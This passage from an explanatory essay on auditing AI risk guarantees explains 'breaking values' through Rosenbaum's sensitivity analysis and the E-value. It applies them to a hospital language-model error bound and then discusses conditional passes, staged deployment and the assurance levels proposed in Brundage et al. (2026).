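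The expiry date matters because a bound that is correct now may be wrong a few months later. Under the Code, a company must update its report if one of the listed conditions occurs, if the model or its use changes materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The date also needs a justification, which outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case found lacking for its four-month period.

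The Code also gives auditors a way to check a company's judgement. Each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. The AI Office could keep these forecasts and compare them with what happens. A company whose models repeatedly reached the next tier a year earlier than forecast would have a weak case for using a small growth margin.

### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

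Medical statisticians developed breaking values because they often can't run experiments. Nobody could assign people at random to smoke, so sceptics could always say that some hidden trait, perhaps a gene, caused both smoking and lung cancer. Researchers couldn't prove that no such trait existed, but they could calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the link.

Paul Rosenbaum's method in *Observational Studies* (2002) starts with pairs of people who look alike in the records. It assumes that hidden differences make one person's odds of smoking at most Γ times the other's. If Γ is 1, no hidden differences matter. The statistician then raises Γ until chance and hidden differences together could explain the result.

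One of his examples uses a study of heavy smokers, each matched with a non-smoker. In 122 pairs, exactly one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of these it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless, the smoker would be the one who died in at most a share

Γ/(1 + Γ)

of these pairs, on average. With Γ = 1 that is half, or 61 pairs, so 110 would be almost impossible. With Γ = 5 it is 83%, or about 102 pairs, and the probability of 110 or more is still below 5%. With Γ = 6 it is 86%, or about 105 pairs, and the probability is about 10%. The breaking value is therefore between 5 and 6. Anyone who wants to blame a hidden trait has to argue that it multiplies the odds of smoking more than fivefold and is also closely tied to lung cancer.

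The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, gives a similar answer without matched pairs. If exposed people have RR times the risk of unexposed people, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A doubled risk has an E-value of 3.4. To explain it away entirely, a hidden trait linked equally strongly to the exposure and the disease would have to make each at least 3.4 times as likely.

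John Ioannidis and colleagues objected in 2019 that the E-value is only a transformation of the result, and that people may find a large one reassuring without asking whether a hidden trait of that strength is plausible. The same warning applies to audits, so an auditor needs separate evidence about the true value to judge whether an assumption is likely to pass its breaking value.

### One audit

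Suppose the hospital whose language model answers patients' questions will now accept wrong answers from the model on up to 10% of all questions. The developer has calibrated the model's threshold for 5%, using 200 labelled cases. It claims that next year's questions will differ from those cases by a total variation distance of at most 0.03. The guaranteed limit on the expected error rate is 5% + 3% = 8%, so the system passes. The breaking value r solves

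5% + r = 10%

and is therefore 0.05. The 10% is a tolerance, which the auditor leaves alone. The 0.03 is a factual claim.

Few hospital managers could say whether a total variation distance will exceed 0.05, so the auditor can instead ask whether new kinds of question could make up more than one in 20. If those questions are entirely new in kind and the rest keep the same mix, the distance equals the new questions' share of the traffic. Suppose the developer got 0.03 by comparing two past months, and the hospital is about to open a children's clinic. The comparison is then weak evidence about next year, and the clinic's questions alone could reach one in 20.

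The auditor next gives a second team the hospital's plans and records, but not the developer's figure. If the second team estimates 0.04, the verdict doesn't change. If it estimates 0.06, the two teams' estimates fall on opposite sides of the breaking value. Averaging them would give 0.045 and a pass, even though neither team had evidence for 0.045. It would be better to find out what the teams assumed differently, which might be how many questions the new clinic will send.

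Exceeding the breaking value means that the guarantee no longer shows that the error rate is within the tolerance. It doesn't make the system unsafe, and the error rate could even fall if the new questions were easy.

The calibrated 5% is an average over calibration sets, and one set in 20 gives a true error rate above roughly 7.7%. If the hospital wants 95% confidence about its own threshold, the breaking value falls from 0.05 to about 0.023, and the developer's claim of 0.03 would fail the audit even if it were exactly right. Before doing any arithmetic, the auditor therefore has to decide whether the tolerance applies to the average or to the hospital's own threshold.

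Breaking values can mislead if the auditor changes only one bound at a time. Suppose the doctors who labelled the calibration cases recognised only a share c of the wrong answers. The true calibrated risk is then 5%/c, and the condition for passing becomes

5%/c + r ≤ 10%

With the claimed shift of 0.03, the share of errors that the labels catch (c) can fall to 71% before the system fails. With perfect labels, the shift can rise to 0.05. But a shift of 0.04 combined with labels that catch 80% of errors gives 10.25%, and the system fails, although neither change would cause a failure on its own. When one weakness could affect several bounds, the auditor should report the combinations that break the conclusion.

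### What 300 fresh cases can show

After the system has run for a month, doctors label the model's responses to 300 questions drawn at random from that month. The auditor can use these cases to measure the error rate in use directly, without trusting the claimed shift. If the cases are independent and the labels are right, the auditor can draw the following conclusions from the number of wrong answers.

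| Wrong answers in 300 | Conclusion, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 21 or fewer | The error rate is below 10% |
| 22 to 32 | None about either 8% or 10% |
| 33 to 39 | The rate is above the developer's 8%, but may be below 10% |
| 40 or more | The rate is above 10% |

The wide middle range is a problem for honest developers. If the true rate is 5%, a 300-case audit will confirm that it is below 10% about 95% of the time. If the true rate is 8%, which is within both the guarantee and the tolerance, the audit will confirm this only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,300 cases.

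Even an excellent result doesn't confirm the developer's bound of 0.03. Fifteen errors in 300 could mean that the questions hardly changed, or that they changed a lot but the new ones were no harder. The sample makes the bound unnecessary for the month it covers, but the hospital still needs a bound for later months, especially if the children's clinic opens by then.

The 300 questions barely test the model on small groups or rare harms. If 15 of them concern children and the model gets all 15 right, its error rate on such questions could still be as high as 18%. If none of the 300 answers would have seriously hurt a patient, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of dangerous answers. A hospital that receives 100,000 questions a year could therefore still get up to 1,000 dangerous answers.

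### When nobody can check the bound

Often there are no fresh cases, because the system isn't in use yet or the harm is too rare to measure. Some would then fail the system. Under Assurance 2.0, an unanswered doubt leaves the claim unsupported, and under the Code a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to take the risk. But nearly every guarantee has at least one premise that nobody can fully check, so a strict auditor would rarely pass anything. Failing systems on this basis also favours developers who disclose fewer assumptions, unless the auditor is good at finding the missing ones.

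Another option is to pass the system with a stated condition. Financial auditors do something similar when they can't obtain enough evidence. Under international auditing standards, they give a qualified opinion if the possible error is material but confined to part of the accounts. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion. An AI auditor could do the same, which would avoid presenting missing evidence as proof of danger.

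Managers and customers may remember that a system passed and forget the condition, so the condition has to be something a named person can monitor. "Provided that the total variation distance stays below 0.05" is useless to a hospital. "Provided that new kinds of question stay below 3% of the traffic, which the head of nursing checks weekly" is much better, because it gives a warning before the traffic reaches the value at which the pass no longer holds, and it makes someone responsible for acting on that warning.

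A third option is to allow a limited deployment that gathers the missing evidence. The Code lists gradual access among its examples of safety measures, and conservative Bayesian inference can justify expanding a fleet in stages. For a month, nurses at the hospital could check every answer before a patient sees it. A wrong answer would then do little harm, and the hospital would get its labelled cases. The evidence is weaker if the company chooses the first users, because people it has vetted may behave differently from the public.

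Limited deployment doesn't work for irreversible harm. Showing that a catastrophe happens at most once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 uses without one, and the very first use could cause one. A developer also can't release a downloadable model to the public as a trial and then recall it.

The right verdict seems to depend on how close a plausible true value is to the value at which the conclusion fails, and on whether someone could notice and stop a failure in time. If a machine's physical slope limit is 2 and the conclusion would still hold at 20, a conditional pass is reasonable. The hospital has a much smaller margin, but it can catch errors early, so a supervised trial makes sense. An audit should reject an argument that a downloadable model is unable to enable a biological attack if a few points of extra elicitation would overturn it.

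### Grades of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, because two auditors can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

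Computer security has long had a similar scale. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a product can receive one of seven evaluation levels. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product's security claims more rigorously. A product with a higher level isn't necessarily more secure, because its claims may be modest.

In a brief audit of a supplied bound, the auditor might have to accept the developer's own comparison of past months. With deeper access, the auditor could draw the 300 cases independently and check that nobody had removed awkward ones, which would make the measured error rate much more trustworthy. But even the most thorough auditor can't observe next year's questions, so a guarantee could come with a high assurance level and still depend on a guess.

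An assurance level would therefore be most useful alongside a list of the bounds the auditor couldn't check and their breaking values. Illinois could require such a list, since its audits don't start until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay leaves about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise. For the hospital, the auditor might write that the error rate is at most 8% on average if the shift is at most 0.03, that the conclusion fails above 0.05, and that the audit expires when the children's clinic opens.
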